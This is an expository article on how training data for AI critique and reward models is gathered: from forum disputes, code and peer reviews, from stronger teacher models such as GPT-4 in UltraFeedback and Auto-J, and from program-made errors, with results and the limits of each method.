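Despite such examples, Wang and colleagues found the forum critiques more informative and more diverse than the paid ones, though less formal. This is plausible, since the paid reviewers only had to compare exercise answers with a correct one. A reply on r/AskVet or r/AskEngineers may come from someone who has treated the animal or built the machine in question and objects to something a reviewer hired for good English would never notice. The disputes are also real, since somebody believed the answer and somebody else took the trouble to contest it.

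The answers in forum data come from people, but a critique model usually has to judge the answers of other models. This difference may have affected Shepherd's results. Human judges preferred Shepherd's critiques to ChatGPT's 66.3% of the time on 52 Reddit questions with answers written by Reddit users, compared with an average of 49.6% across all seven test sets. The Reddit questions were too new for ChatGPT to have trained on them, which may explain part of the gap, but they were also the test set most like Shepherd's forum data.

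Forum replies also depend on context that the training example leaves out. A reply may refer to another comment in the thread, or to a linked page that answered the question. Dropping every example with a link removes some critiques that would make no sense without the linked page, but it also removes critiques that cite a source.

When an author edits an answer after a critique, the edit is better evidence than votes that the critique was right, because the author has the most reason to defend the answer. But edits are so common that many must have other causes, and an author who edits after a critique may only be fixing a spelling mistake. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) studied 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow. On the median site, 32% of answers from 2021 and 2022 had their text edited within 30 days, mostly by their own authors.

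Liu notes that the public copy of Stack Exchange stores only the latest version of each answer. If a critique led to a correction, pairing it with that version would teach a model to complain about a fault that is no longer there, so anyone who mines edits has to recover the earlier text from the revision history.

### Code review: comments tied to a change

In code review, programmers comment on specific lines of a proposed change before the project accepts it, and the next version of the code shows whether those lines changed. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) uses this record to compare comments from automated reviewers with human ones. Its human sample includes only English comments that opened a discussion, on changes that the project later accepted. Keeping only the first comment in each discussion removed nearly half of the candidates, and 1,166 comments from 51 projects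 remained. Language models then judged whether each comment had led to a change in the code.

That project measured how useful the comments were, but a similar record can also supply a reward for training. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) introduces CoRAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write review comments. One version of the reward depends on how similar the comment's meaning is to that of the human reviewer's comment. Another depends on whether the comment leads to a correct fix, so a valid comment can earn a reward even if the human didn't think of it.

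### Peer review: what the authors did in reply

Reviews of scientific papers are longer and more expert than most forum replies, and several computer science conferences publish them on a site called OpenReview, along with the authors' responses. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RbtAct*, used those responses to rank the reviewers' comments. They worked from 16,583 reviews of 4,825 papers submitted to one conference, ICLR 2024:

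1. They split each review into single criticisms, using the reviewer's own numbering where there was one and GPT-5 where there wasn't.
2. They matched each criticism to the passage of the authors' response that dealt with it, and dropped uncertain matches. This left 75,542 pairs.
3. GPT-5 sorted the responses into five kinds. From best to worst for the criticism, the authors had made a concrete revision, given a specific plan, promised vaguely to revise, defended the paper without changing it, or deflected the point.
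4. A small open model first learned to imitate 13,300 of the criticisms. It then trained on 21,822 pairs of criticisms of the same paper on the same topic, which taught it to favor the one that had led to more action.

The labels were fairly reliable, since GPT-5 chose the same one of the five kinds as human annotators 89% of the time. Three experienced reviewers rated the resulting model's comments on 50 papers. They gave its comments an average of 3.46 out of 5 for how easily authors could act on them, compared with 3.28 for the same model after imitation alone and 3.38 for GPT-5-chat, a much larger model. But they rated GPT-5-chat's comments more helpful overall, 4.47 against 4.26, and slightly better grounded in the paper.

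This pattern fits the limits of judging criticisms by how authors respond. Authors want their paper accepted, so they may add an experiment they consider pointless because a reviewer asked for it. They are more likely to argue against a correct criticism of a flaw that nobody can repair, and the ranking then places that criticism below a request for one more citation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that responses can include strategic promises. Comparing criticisms only within one paper and topic limits the problem, and they also report that the gains did not come only from minor issues. ARIES, an earlier dataset they discuss, links reviews to edits in the paper, which at least shows whether authors kept their promises.

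*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, collected about 40,000 criticisms with their responses from 15,819 papers at three conferences. GPT-5.4 read each criticism together with the authors' response and rewrote it as a precise claim about the fault, plus advice on how to fix it. The response could show, for instance, which experiment had settled the matter. People who checked 500 of the rewritten criticisms found 84.8% acceptable. If that rate holds for the whole set, around 6,000 examples are flawed. The trained model gave more usable advice than earlier models built for reviewing, but human judges still found it lacking in technical accuracy.

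Every example in that dataset concerns a weakness that a reviewer raised, so the model had no training examples of papers without the fault in question. Shepherd's forum data at least included replies that mostly agreed with the answer.

*EchoReview* (2026) takes its critiques from later papers instead of reviews. Its 16,306 examples are built from how researchers cited papers published between 2020 and 2022, and they cover both strengths and weaknesses. Researchers citing a paper have the benefit of hindsight, but this is also a drawback for training, because a weakness that emerged only from later experiments may be impossible to find in the paper itself.

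None of these methods shows whether a reviewer was right. Expert reviewers make mistakes, and *Defend* (2026) describes ReviewCritique, a 2024 dataset that marks passages in reviews containing errors or misunderstandings. Those marks are meta-critiques, and someone had to judge the reviews to produce them.

### Fewer questions, and fewer experts to answer them

New forum material has become scarce, at least for programming. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions on Stack Overflow:

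| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of new questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots are not the only cause, but the steepest fall came afterwards. The site would receive under 12,000 questions a year at the September rate. Each post provides at most one critique, and most posts fail the filters, so a year of new questions would yield far fewer critiques than the 6,700 that Shepherd took from forums.

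The questions people still ask are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade the difficulty of a sample of Stack Overflow questions about Python. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Harder questions could lead to more valuable disputes, but if the same shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

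Critiques also require people who can spot the mistakes. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). On a smaller site in the same network, experts left before the number of questions fell. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the most established users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but 10.9% in 2022, and that questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025.

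Posting on Reddit has held up much better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities, including r/AskDocs, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Posts fell by 18% in a group of communities for idle curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive, but that group had already been shrinking at the same rate. These figures cover only the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

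### Machine-written posts among the human ones

Some newer forum text comes from language models, which defeats the purpose of collecting it as human data. Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT five days after its release, and many sister sites followed. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) finds that answers that a detector attributed to models became significantly less common on sites with a ban, but did not disappear.

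Liu searched 3.8 million Stack Exchange answers for words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". By 2023 their use had risen to about 14% above its earlier trend. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, it rose by about 29% compared with similar ordinary words, and on the most edited third it didn't rise at all. Sites with many edits might therefore be better sources of recent human text, and they also offer more evidence of which critiques worked. But Liu could not observe who used a model, and an author who rewrites a chatbot's answer may remove these words without changing its content.

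Vote thresholds like Shepherd's would let machine-written text through. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a conservative detector over longer Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. Machine-written text was rare overall but reached 6.33% of such comments in r/askscience in July 2023. It received about as many votes as human writing, and in a few cases more.

Ibrahim and Zaki's findings are more reassuring about comments, which supply both the answers and the critiques in Shepherd's scheme. They found that between 2021–22 and 2024–25, machine-written comments grew no more in advice communities than in hobby communities. However, that comparison could not detect an equal rise in both groups. They also left out texts shorter than 200 characters, which would exclude many replies such as "this is wrong".

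Contamination would also reduce the diversity that made forum critiques attractive. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* that model-written comments were less varied than human comments on the same YouTube videos, even when many different models wrote them. Peer reviews could have the same problem because reviewers now use language models to draft them. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) breaks reviews into single claims to study how similar they have become. The ICLR 2024 reviews used in *RbtAct* date from about a year after ChatGPT's release.

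One way around this is to use old text. Tripto and colleagues took their human comments from 2018 and 2019 for this reason, and Shepherd's training data ends in December 2021. An archive that old still has plenty of disputes about arithmetic, cooking or medieval history, but none about software released since. KIberblick points out that there are now hardly any public questions and answers about newer programming tools.

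## How are critiques distilled from a stronger model?

Public disputes about newer subjects are getting scarce, but a strong language model can criticize as many answers as a developer can pay for. Distilling these critiques into a smaller model, the student, became a practice in 2023, usually with GPT-4 as the teacher. That year, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 write a quarter of a million critiques from a single prompt for the UltraFeedback dataset. Li and colleagues, who introduced the critique model Auto-J in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, collected fewer than 4,400, but they wrote detailed criteria for GPT-4 to follow and checked most of its verdicts against human preferences.

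### UltraFeedback: one prompt for every answer

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, which included real conversations with ChatGPT and questions based on false premises. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, and collected 255,864 answers in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included several sizes of the same model family. Models in one family tend to write in a similar style, so good and bad answers in the data often sound alike, and a model trained on them is less likely to learn to judge by style. Each model also received a randomly chosen rule of behavior, such as admitting uncertainty, which made the answers more varied.

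GPT-4 then produced scores and critiques in separate requests. Cui and colleagues worried that the scores would be subjective and vary from run to run, so they split quality into instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. That way, GPT-4 didn't have to decide how much a false fact should count against an otherwise helpful answer. They also defined each score from 1 to 5. On instruction-following, for example, a 2 meant that the answer handled one aspect poorly, and a 4 meant that it had only minor deviations. GPT-4 scored all four answers to an instruction side by side, which made it more likely to hold them to the same standard, and it gave a reason for each score.

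The prompt for the critiques was much simpler. GPT-4 had to act as a teacher and give specific, constructive feedback on a student's answer. It could not reveal the correct answer or add requirements that the instruction didn't contain, and it didn't need to be polite. Each critique had to end with an overall score from 1 to 10. The critiques averaged 143 tokens, about twice the length of the paid critiques in Shepherd's data.

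### What the critiques lacked

GPT-4 saw only one answer when it wrote each critique, and the prompt didn't define what a score of 6 or 8 meant. If it called one answer vague but didn't criticize an equally vague one, nothing in the process would reveal the inconsistency. Seeing a second answer, as HelpSteer3's annotators did, can also help a critic notice what the first one left out.

Cui and colleagues trained two reward models that give a rough idea of how much side-by-side scoring mattered. Both were trained on the same mix of data, except that one used UltraFeedback's averaged side-by-side scores and the other used the overall scores at the end of the critiques. On four datasets of human preferences, the model with side-by-side scores picked the preferred answer 71.0% of the time and the other model 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the results were 65.2% and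 62.0%. Neither model had trained on WebGPT data, so it was the fairest test of the four.

Cui and colleagues suggest two explanations. Four separate scores may be more precise than one overall number, or GPT-4 may apply inconsistent standards to answers it sees alone. The experiment changed both things at once, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only the scores, not the text, and a critique can describe a real flaw even when its score is too high. But a student model that imitates these critiques learns to write the score along with the text.

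### UltraCM, trained on the critiques alone

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, only on the 255,864 critiques. They named the result UltraCM and tested it by having GPT-4 rate its critiques from 1 to 7 on questions from nine datasets, which covered areas including common sense, open-ended requests, code and mathematics.

| Model | Average rating by GPT-4 |
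|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.17 |
| UltraCM | 5.92 |
| SelFee | 5.41 |
| WizardLM | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | 5.28 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 5.03 |
| Shepherd (a copy trained by others) | 3.23 |

UltraCM is best compared with WizardLM, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 Chat, general-purpose models built on the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. It beat all three, so imitating critiques taught it something that ordinary chat training had not. It remained clearly behind ChatGPT on code. However, all these ratings came from GPT-4, UltraCM's own teacher, which may have favored critiques that resembled its own. The low score for Shepherd is weak evidence about the original model, whose weights Meta never released.

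One of UltraCM's critiques seems to reflect the tutor prompt. It responds to an answer that calculates the price of a hotel stay from 5 pm to 10 am as if it lasted 13 hours. UltraCM correctly points out that the stay is 17 hours and recommends redoing the calculation, but it doesn't work out the new total, unlike the example critiques in Shepherd's guidelines. It then adds a paragraph of general advice about double-checking and accuracy, and scores the wrong answer 6 out of 10. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that UltraCM's suggestions are sometimes needlessly long.

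### Auto-J: criteria first

Li and colleagues began by deciding what GPT-4 should look for. They divided requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning an event, explaining code or writing song lyrics, and wrote 332 criteria. A plan, for example, should be feasible and cover all the essential details, while accuracy matters in almost every scenario. A small classifier assigned requests to scenarios. It was right about 73% of the time in testing, so GPT-4 must sometimes have received criteria for the wrong scenario.

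For comparisons of two answers, Li and colleagues used pairs that people had already judged. They gave GPT-4 the criteria and told it to name only the factors that clearly separated the answers, including any that weren't in the criteria. GPT-4 then chose one answer or declared a tie. They discarded the verdicts that contradicted the human ones and kept at most 100 examples per scenario, which left 3,436 comparisons.

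They also collected 960 critiques of single answers. Giving GPT-4 the criteria made these critiques worse because it stuck too closely to the list, so they had it write one critique with the criteria and another without them. In a third request, GPT-4 merged the two and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

In one example, a user asks for a five-day trip to France and gets a plan for only four days. Both critiques mention the missing day. The critique written without criteria adds that traveling from Paris to the Riviera would use up much of day four. The critique written with criteria adds that the plan has no timetable, no budget and too few unusual places. The merged critique keeps all of these points and rates the plan 5. Merging brings in real faults that were missing from one critique, but it has no step for removing minor complaints, such as the lack of a budget the user never asked for.

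No human judgments were used to filter the single-answer critiques, which tend to pile up objections, and Auto-J seems to have learned to do the same. In an example that Li and colleagues print, it criticizes a grilled salmon recipe for lacking specific cooking times, then quotes the times the recipe gives. It also says the recipe doesn't explain well enough how to tell when the fish is done, although the recipe says to cook it until it flakes easily with a fork.

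### What the student sees

GPT-4 wrote the critiques with the criteria in its prompt, but Auto-J was trained to reproduce them from only the request and the answer. When Li and colleagues tried including the criteria in the training inputs, the trained models often just paraphrased the list. Without them, Auto-J has to learn what matters in each kind of request. This worked reasonably well for unfamiliar requests. When Li and colleagues removed eight scenarios from the training data, agreement with human preferences on those scenarios fell only from 56.8% to 55.7%.

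Language models often favor an answer because of its position. To counter this, each comparison appears twice in the training data, the second time with the answers swapped and the critique's references to "Response 1" and "Response 2" changed to match. A student that always preferred the first answer would be wrong on one version of every pair that wasn't a tie.

### How much the student loses

Li and colleagues tested Auto-J, which also has 13 billion parameters, on 1,392 pairs of answers. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human preference and stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. Auto-J was correct on 54.8% of the pairs and GPT-4 on 61.9%. LLaMA 2 Chat, the model Auto-J was trained from, was correct on 29.0%.

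Much of that improvement came from consistency. LLaMA 2 Chat gave the same verdict in both orders for 47.8% of pairs, Auto-J for 83.4% and GPT-4 for 85.9%. On the pairs where each model was consistent, LLaMA 2 Chat was right about 61% of the time, Auto-J 66% and GPT-4 72%. These are different sets of pairs, and LLaMA 2 Chat may have been consistent mainly on easy ones. Still, Auto-J nearly matched GPT-4, its teacher, in consistency but trailed it by more in picking the better answer.

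Auto-J scored 58.0% on everyday advice and explanations, almost equal to GPT-4's 58.3%. It trailed GPT-4 by about 14 points on summaries and 12 on exam questions. Judging these requires checking a text or solving a problem, which a few thousand examples can't teach a small model to do reliably. But Auto-J also trailed by 12 points on creative writing, so a lack of these skills doesn't fully explain the gaps.

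The filter dropped every pair on which GPT-4 disagreed with people, which may have done some harm too. People called 27% of the test pairs a tie, but ties make up only 7% of the training comparisons. GPT-4 probably declared few ties, so the filter would have removed most pairs that people considered equal. It also left the student model with only the cases that GPT-4 could already handle.

Writing critiques didn't make Auto-J better at choosing between responses. Li and colleagues trained another model on the same comparisons with the critiques removed, and it agreed with people 55.0% of the time. The critiques added an explanation, and both human and GPT-4 judges preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's more often than the reverse. GPT-4 wrote its critiques for that test from a plain prompt, without the criteria or the merging, so Auto-J had learned from critiques produced more carefully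 than those it was compared with.

### Scale, curation and two variants

UltraFeedback has 58 times as many critiques as Auto-J's dataset, so the student model is trained on far more subjects and kinds of mistake. But if GPT-4 regularly misjudges a certain kind of answer, a larger dataset only contains more examples of the same misjudgment. Li and colleagues could remove some of these by comparing GPT-4's judgments with human preferences, but this limited them to answers that people had already judged. Both teams trained models with 13 billion parameters, but they used different tests, so their results don't show which approach is better.

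SelFee's dataset is even larger, with 316,026 critiques by Cui and colleagues' count. ChatGPT, a weaker teacher than GPT-4, wrote the answers, the feedback and the revised answers. The critiques are also shorter, averaging 89 tokens. These differences may explain SelFee's lower rating in the table above, although the model was also built on an older version of LLaMA.

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the flawed answers as well as the critiques. The researchers wrote 50 scoring guides by hand, each describing what would earn each score from 1 to 5 on some quality, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. It then wrote 20 instructions for each guide. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one meant to deserve each score, with matching critiques. The 100,000 critiques are spread evenly over the five scores, so a student model can't do well by always guessing a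 middle score.

This resembles planting an error, since the verdict is fixed before anyone writes the critique. It is less exact, though, because nobody checks that an answer written to deserve a score of 3 actually deserves it. When GPT-4 later scored such answers without being shown the intended scores, its scores correlated with them at only about 0.74.

Unlike Auto-J, Prometheus receives the scoring guide as part of its input, along with a reference answer that would earn a 5. Kim and colleagues removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed, using a student with 7 billion parameters:

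| Training data | Correlation on similar test data | Correlation on Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.860 | 0.457 |
| Without the scoring guide | 0.837 | 0.355 |
| Without the critiques | 0.668 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.349 |

Removing the critiques hurt performance a lot on test data made by the same recipe, where the reference scores are those GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the answers. It hurt much less on Vicuna Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot requests that GPT-4 had scored separately. Part of the critiques' benefit may therefore have been in helping the student recognize how GPT-4 writes when told to aim for a certain score. The reference answer mattered in both tests. The task is easier for the student, as it was for Shepherd's paid reviewers, when a good answer is provided, but someone has to supply that answer whenever the model is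 used.

### Reasoning models as teachers

By 2025, developers could use reasoning models as teachers. These models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so their critiques are much longer than the short paragraphs in UltraFeedback. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two reasoning models to train generative reward models that choose between two answers.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote critiques of pairs of answers for which the preferred answer was known. About a quarter of the critiques reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. Auto-J's rule would have discarded these pairs. Chen and colleagues instead gave the question, the failed critique and the correct verdict to OpenAI's o3, which wrote a new critique that reached that verdict. This keeps difficult pairs in the training data, but because o3 was given the verdict in advance, any mistake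 in the recorded preference left the student model with a well-written argument for the worse answer.

RM-R1 also has no fixed list of criteria. The model is prompted to classify each question as chat or reasoning. On a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. On a chat question, it writes criteria with percentage weights and then applies them, whereas Li and colleagues wrote the criteria for Auto-J by hand.

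For example, when RM-R1 compared answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected one answer partly for listing "vision loss", which it judged not to be a typical symptom. Chen and colleagues present this as a success, since a model trained without the distilled critiques had chosen the rejected answer for its clear and comprehensive list. But the objection is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

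Longer critiques did lead to better verdicts. When Chen and colleagues raised the length limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, the average accuracy of one of the 14-billion-parameter models rose. Training on the distilled critiques also helped. A 32-billion-parameter model that imitated them averaged 79.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for the same model trained only on the verdicts for the same pairs. Auto-J had shown no such benefit, possibly because its critiques contained much less of the working that leads to the verdict, though the newer student model was also larger and more capable.

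### Checking a solution step by step

For mathematics, *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary chat model as the teacher and prompted it several times to get long critiques. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. The critiques started from solutions in PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong.

1. The teacher criticizes one step at a time, up to the first wrong step. When asked about a whole solution at once, it tended to write a sentence or two per step and repeat the solution's own reasoning.
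2. It reads its critique of each step and either checks the step by a different method or looks for a flaw in the critique.
3. Yang and colleagues keep the solution only if the teacher's second verdict on every step matches the human label.
4. The teacher merges the two critiques of each step into one, and the results are joined into a critique of the whole solution.

About 4,500 critiques remained, covering some 27,800 steps. On about 1,300 of these steps, the teacher corrected a wrong first verdict. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept these corrections so that the student would learn to re-examine its own first verdicts.

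The F1 score used to measure the results combines how often a model finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution with how often it accepts a correct one. A model that approves everything, or objects to everything, scores zero. Training a 7-billion-parameter student to imitate the 4,500 critiques raised its score from 34.1 to 54.1. The teacher, which is ten times larger, scored 54.6 on the same task with an ordinary prompt.

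### A small set to start reinforcement learning

RM-R1 and DeepCritic both began with imitation and then used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The second stage raised DeepCritic's score from 54.1 to 67.1, well above its teacher's score and above the 58.2 of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. When the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, used DeepCritic's critiques to revise its own solutions to 500 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. Critiques from the 7-billion-parameter student before this training had lowered the teacher's accuracy slightly.

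Yang and colleagues print one of the finished model's critiques to show how thorough it is. The problem is to find the smallest sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. If x is the smallest integer and y² is the sum, then 4x + 12 = y². The solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critique works through the algebra at length, concludes that y only has to be even, and rejects the claim as too strong.

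But the claim is true. Writing y as 2k gives x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd, so 2k − 2 and 2k + 2 are both multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. The critic never used the fact that x is even, and argued that the claim was false. It could fairly have objected instead that the solution gave no proof.

How much the distilled critiques matter once reinforcement learning follows is less clear. Chen and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs:

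| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5% |
| The same, and the model writes its own criteria | 90.1% |
| The same, and it sorts questions into chat and reasoning | 90.8% |
| The same, after imitating distilled critiques | 91.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough. But the distilled critiques added only 0.6 points on this benchmark, which has about 3,000 examples, so chance could account for much of the difference. The critiques may matter more for keeping training stable. With a 14-billion-parameter model, rewards fell sharply near the end of training when reinforcement learning was used alone, and rose smoothly when it followed distillation.

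The teacher's text doesn't have to be critiques, either. Chen and colleagues also started from models trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and gave them no distilled critiques. After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% on the three benchmarks, against 81.2% for the version trained on distilled critiques. The 7-billion-parameter version did worse than its counterpart, with 69.2% against 73.9%. Apparently, a large model that has learned to reason from a teacher can use that skill to critique, while a small one gains more from seeing critiques.

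The datasets also differ in what happens when the teacher reaches the wrong verdict:

| Dataset | Teacher | Critiques | If the teacher's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 255,864 | It stays in the data |
| Auto-J, comparisons | GPT-4 | 3,436 | Li and colleagues drop the pair |
| Auto-J, single answers | GPT-4 | 960 | It stays in the data |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 100,000 | GPT-4 knows the intended score in advance |
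| RM-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | About 8,700 | o3 rewrites the critique to fit the label |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-72B | About 4,500 | Yang and colleagues drop the solution unless the second attempt is right |

### Which newer models still need a teacher's critiques?

Projects from 2026 use the imitation stage for different purposes. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) fine-tunes on a curated set of critiques before reinforcement learning, because the untrained models often reason poorly in the middle of a critique. The reinforcement learning stage uses an outcome reward, so only the fine-tuning stage directly shows the model what good reasoning in a critique looks like. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* trains in a similar order, and the resulting model can either answer questions or criticize answers, depending on the prompt.

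*ReCrit* (2026) relies much less on imitation. It trains models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to improve scientific solutions after receiving criticism. A short warm-up teaches the models only a stable format, so that software can read and score their output reliably. Reinforcement learning then teaches them when to change a solution.

Other recent models, including *Stepwise Think-Critique*, *CriticGen* and *MuseCritic*, still rely on teachers for the content of their critiques. For mathematical solutions, a few thousand critiques can be enough to begin with, because someone can label the steps right or wrong and training can continue on those labels. Teachers remain useful for *MuseCritic* because it judges songs, which have no answer key to train on after the imitation stage.

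### Letting the student write first

However good the teacher is, ordinary distillation trains the student only to continue critiques that the teacher began. If the student later writes its own critique and misreads the answer in the first sentence, it has had little training in how to recover.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the critique. The teacher then computes its own probabilities for each next token in that critique, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes and provides far more feedback than a single reward for the verdict. *RM-OPD* (2026) applies this method to generative reward models. Because the method requires the teacher's probabilities and not just its text, open models are easier to use as teachers than models available only through a company's interface.

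In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a weaker model writes critiques that help train a stronger one, which reverses the usual direction. Each round's critiques respond to the strong model's latest answers, so they continue to address its current mistakes as it improves. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses no separate teacher. In self-distillation, a model given extra information, such as written feedback, typically serves as the teacher for a copy of itself that doesn't have it.

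## Can a critique model be trained without human writers or a stronger teacher?

Developers of the most advanced models have no stronger teacher. People are not always a good substitute, since OpenAI's labelers overlooked faults in short summaries, and its contractors wrote worse critiques of code than CriticGPT did. Developers have tried two alternatives. One is to have a program create or locate the mistake, so that the right critique is already known. The other is to have the model itself write many critiques and keep those that pass some check.

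### A program that knows the mistake

The simplest example is the six-digit addition task from Saunders and colleagues. One question is 505579 + 900050, and the model's answer is 1505629. A short program computes the correct sum, 1405629, compares the digits, and writes that the digit at index 6, counting from the right, should be 4.

This error was a model's own mistake, not one the program planted. Saunders and colleagues first trained the model on 100,000 problems with correct answers, then collected the mistakes it still made. The next round of training used 100,000 of its answers, half of them wrong, and a program-written critique of each wrong answer.

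In another task, a logic puzzle, the model has to set each letter to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. If *a* and *f* are false and *g* is true, the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*" fails, and naming that clause is enough for the critique.

These critiques are always correct and cost almost nothing, but anyone who has a program that can write them can also use it to check the answers directly, without a critique model. Saunders and colleagues used the tasks to study how the ability to criticize changes with model size, since the same kind of program could also grade the model's critiques.

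### Wrong clicks on a computer screen

Program-made errors are more useful when a program can spoil a correct answer but can't recognize a natural mistake. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, applied this to agents that operate computers and phones. Their critique model reads the task, the earlier steps, a screenshot and the agent's next action, and judges the action before the agent carries it out. Recordings of completed tasks supplied about 160,000 correct actions. Rules then produced about 150,000 wrong ones of four kinds:

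- **Failed operation:** typing before clicking on the text field, repeating a click that already worked, or scrolling past the end of a page.
- **Failed recovery:** carrying on from an unexpected screen instead of going back.
- **Mistimed ending:** stopping before the task is complete, or continuing afterwards.
- **Wrong element:** clicking on a different button or field.

To test these errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 wrong ones. In one version, the wrong actions were generated with the rules. In the other, they were actions that GPT-4o had labeled as wrong. They tested both versions on 738 actions that a model had proposed and human experts had judged.

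| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| Errors labeled by GPT-4o | 55.4% |
| Errors made by rules | 60.0% |

The two trained models differ by 34 test actions, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The model trained on rule-made errors beat the untrained model by only 13 actions, which could easily be chance. Training on the full dataset raised accuracy to 63.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 68.0%, about the same as GPT-5.

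As with the planted bugs in CriticGPT's training, artificial mistakes with reliable labels may be more useful than real ones with doubtful labels. But the rules are not fully reliable, because they treat a click on any button other than the recorded one as wrong, and people can often complete a task in more than one way. For the test set, the experts accepted actions that differed from the recording if they still advanced the task.

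OS-Oracle also relied on a teacher. The rules supplied the verdict and the type of error, but GPT-4o wrote the reasons, and Wu and colleagues told it in advance what was wrong with each bad action. A teacher with this information doesn't have to be a good critic. GPT-4o tended to lower an agent's success rate when it judged the agent's actions live, whereas the finished OS-Oracle model raised the rate on one benchmark from 29.2% to 31.0%.

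### Why artificial errors may not prepare a model for its own

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, got much worse results with multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained small models on worked solutions. In a fifth of the solutions, a program had inserted wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. On Sudoku, one of the models recognized 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, sometimes announcing a mistake and then repeating it.

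The inserted errors looked realistic. For multiplication, the researchers took natural errors and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each step. These versions included over 95% of the natural errors, word for word.

The difference probably comes from where the errors occur. The program inserted errors at random positions, so many of them replaced steps the model would have gotten right and would have stood out to it. A natural error occurs at a step where the model rates the wrong result as plausible. This experiment tested whether models catch their own errors, so a critique model reading another model's answers might do better. But the result is a reason for caution about training a model on artificial errors and then having it criticize its own answers.

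McAleese and colleagues had suggested training models to plant errors, and *SPC* (2025) applies a version of this to reasoning problems. One model rewrites a correct step as a wrong one, and a critique model tries to catch it. To check that the new step is wrong, another model finishes the solution several times from each version. The error counts only if the success rate is at least 75% from the original step and zero from the altered one. This gives reliable labels without human reviewers, but it requires known final answers and leaves out errors that a solver can recover from.

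Creating realistic errors in longer work may still require examples annotated by people. *CORRECT* (2025) describes a benchmark of mistakes made by groups of cooperating agents. People first annotated a small set of real failures, and GPT-5 then adapted them to other records.

### Critic-RM: the model writes, preferences filter

The other approach needs no artificial errors. Yu and colleagues call their method Critic-RM, and they used it to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score:

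1. They collect pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. People supplied most of these preferences. For mathematics, the better answer is the one with the correct result.
2. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a score from 1 to 10.
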